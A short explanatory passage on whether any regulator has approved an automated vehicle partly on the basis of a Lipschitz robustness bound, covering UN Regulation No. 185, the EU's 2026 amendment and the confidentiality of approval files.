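It is unknown whether any authority has approved a vehicle partly on the basis of a Lipschitz bound. Manufacturers generally keep the technical parts of their approval files confidential, and neither the UN session reports nor the EU's 2026 amendment mentions such a case. Authorities cannot grant approvals under UN Regulation No. 185 until it enters into force, but the EU has been able to approve fully automated vehicles since 2022, so an unpublished file that relies on Lipschitz evidence could already exist there.
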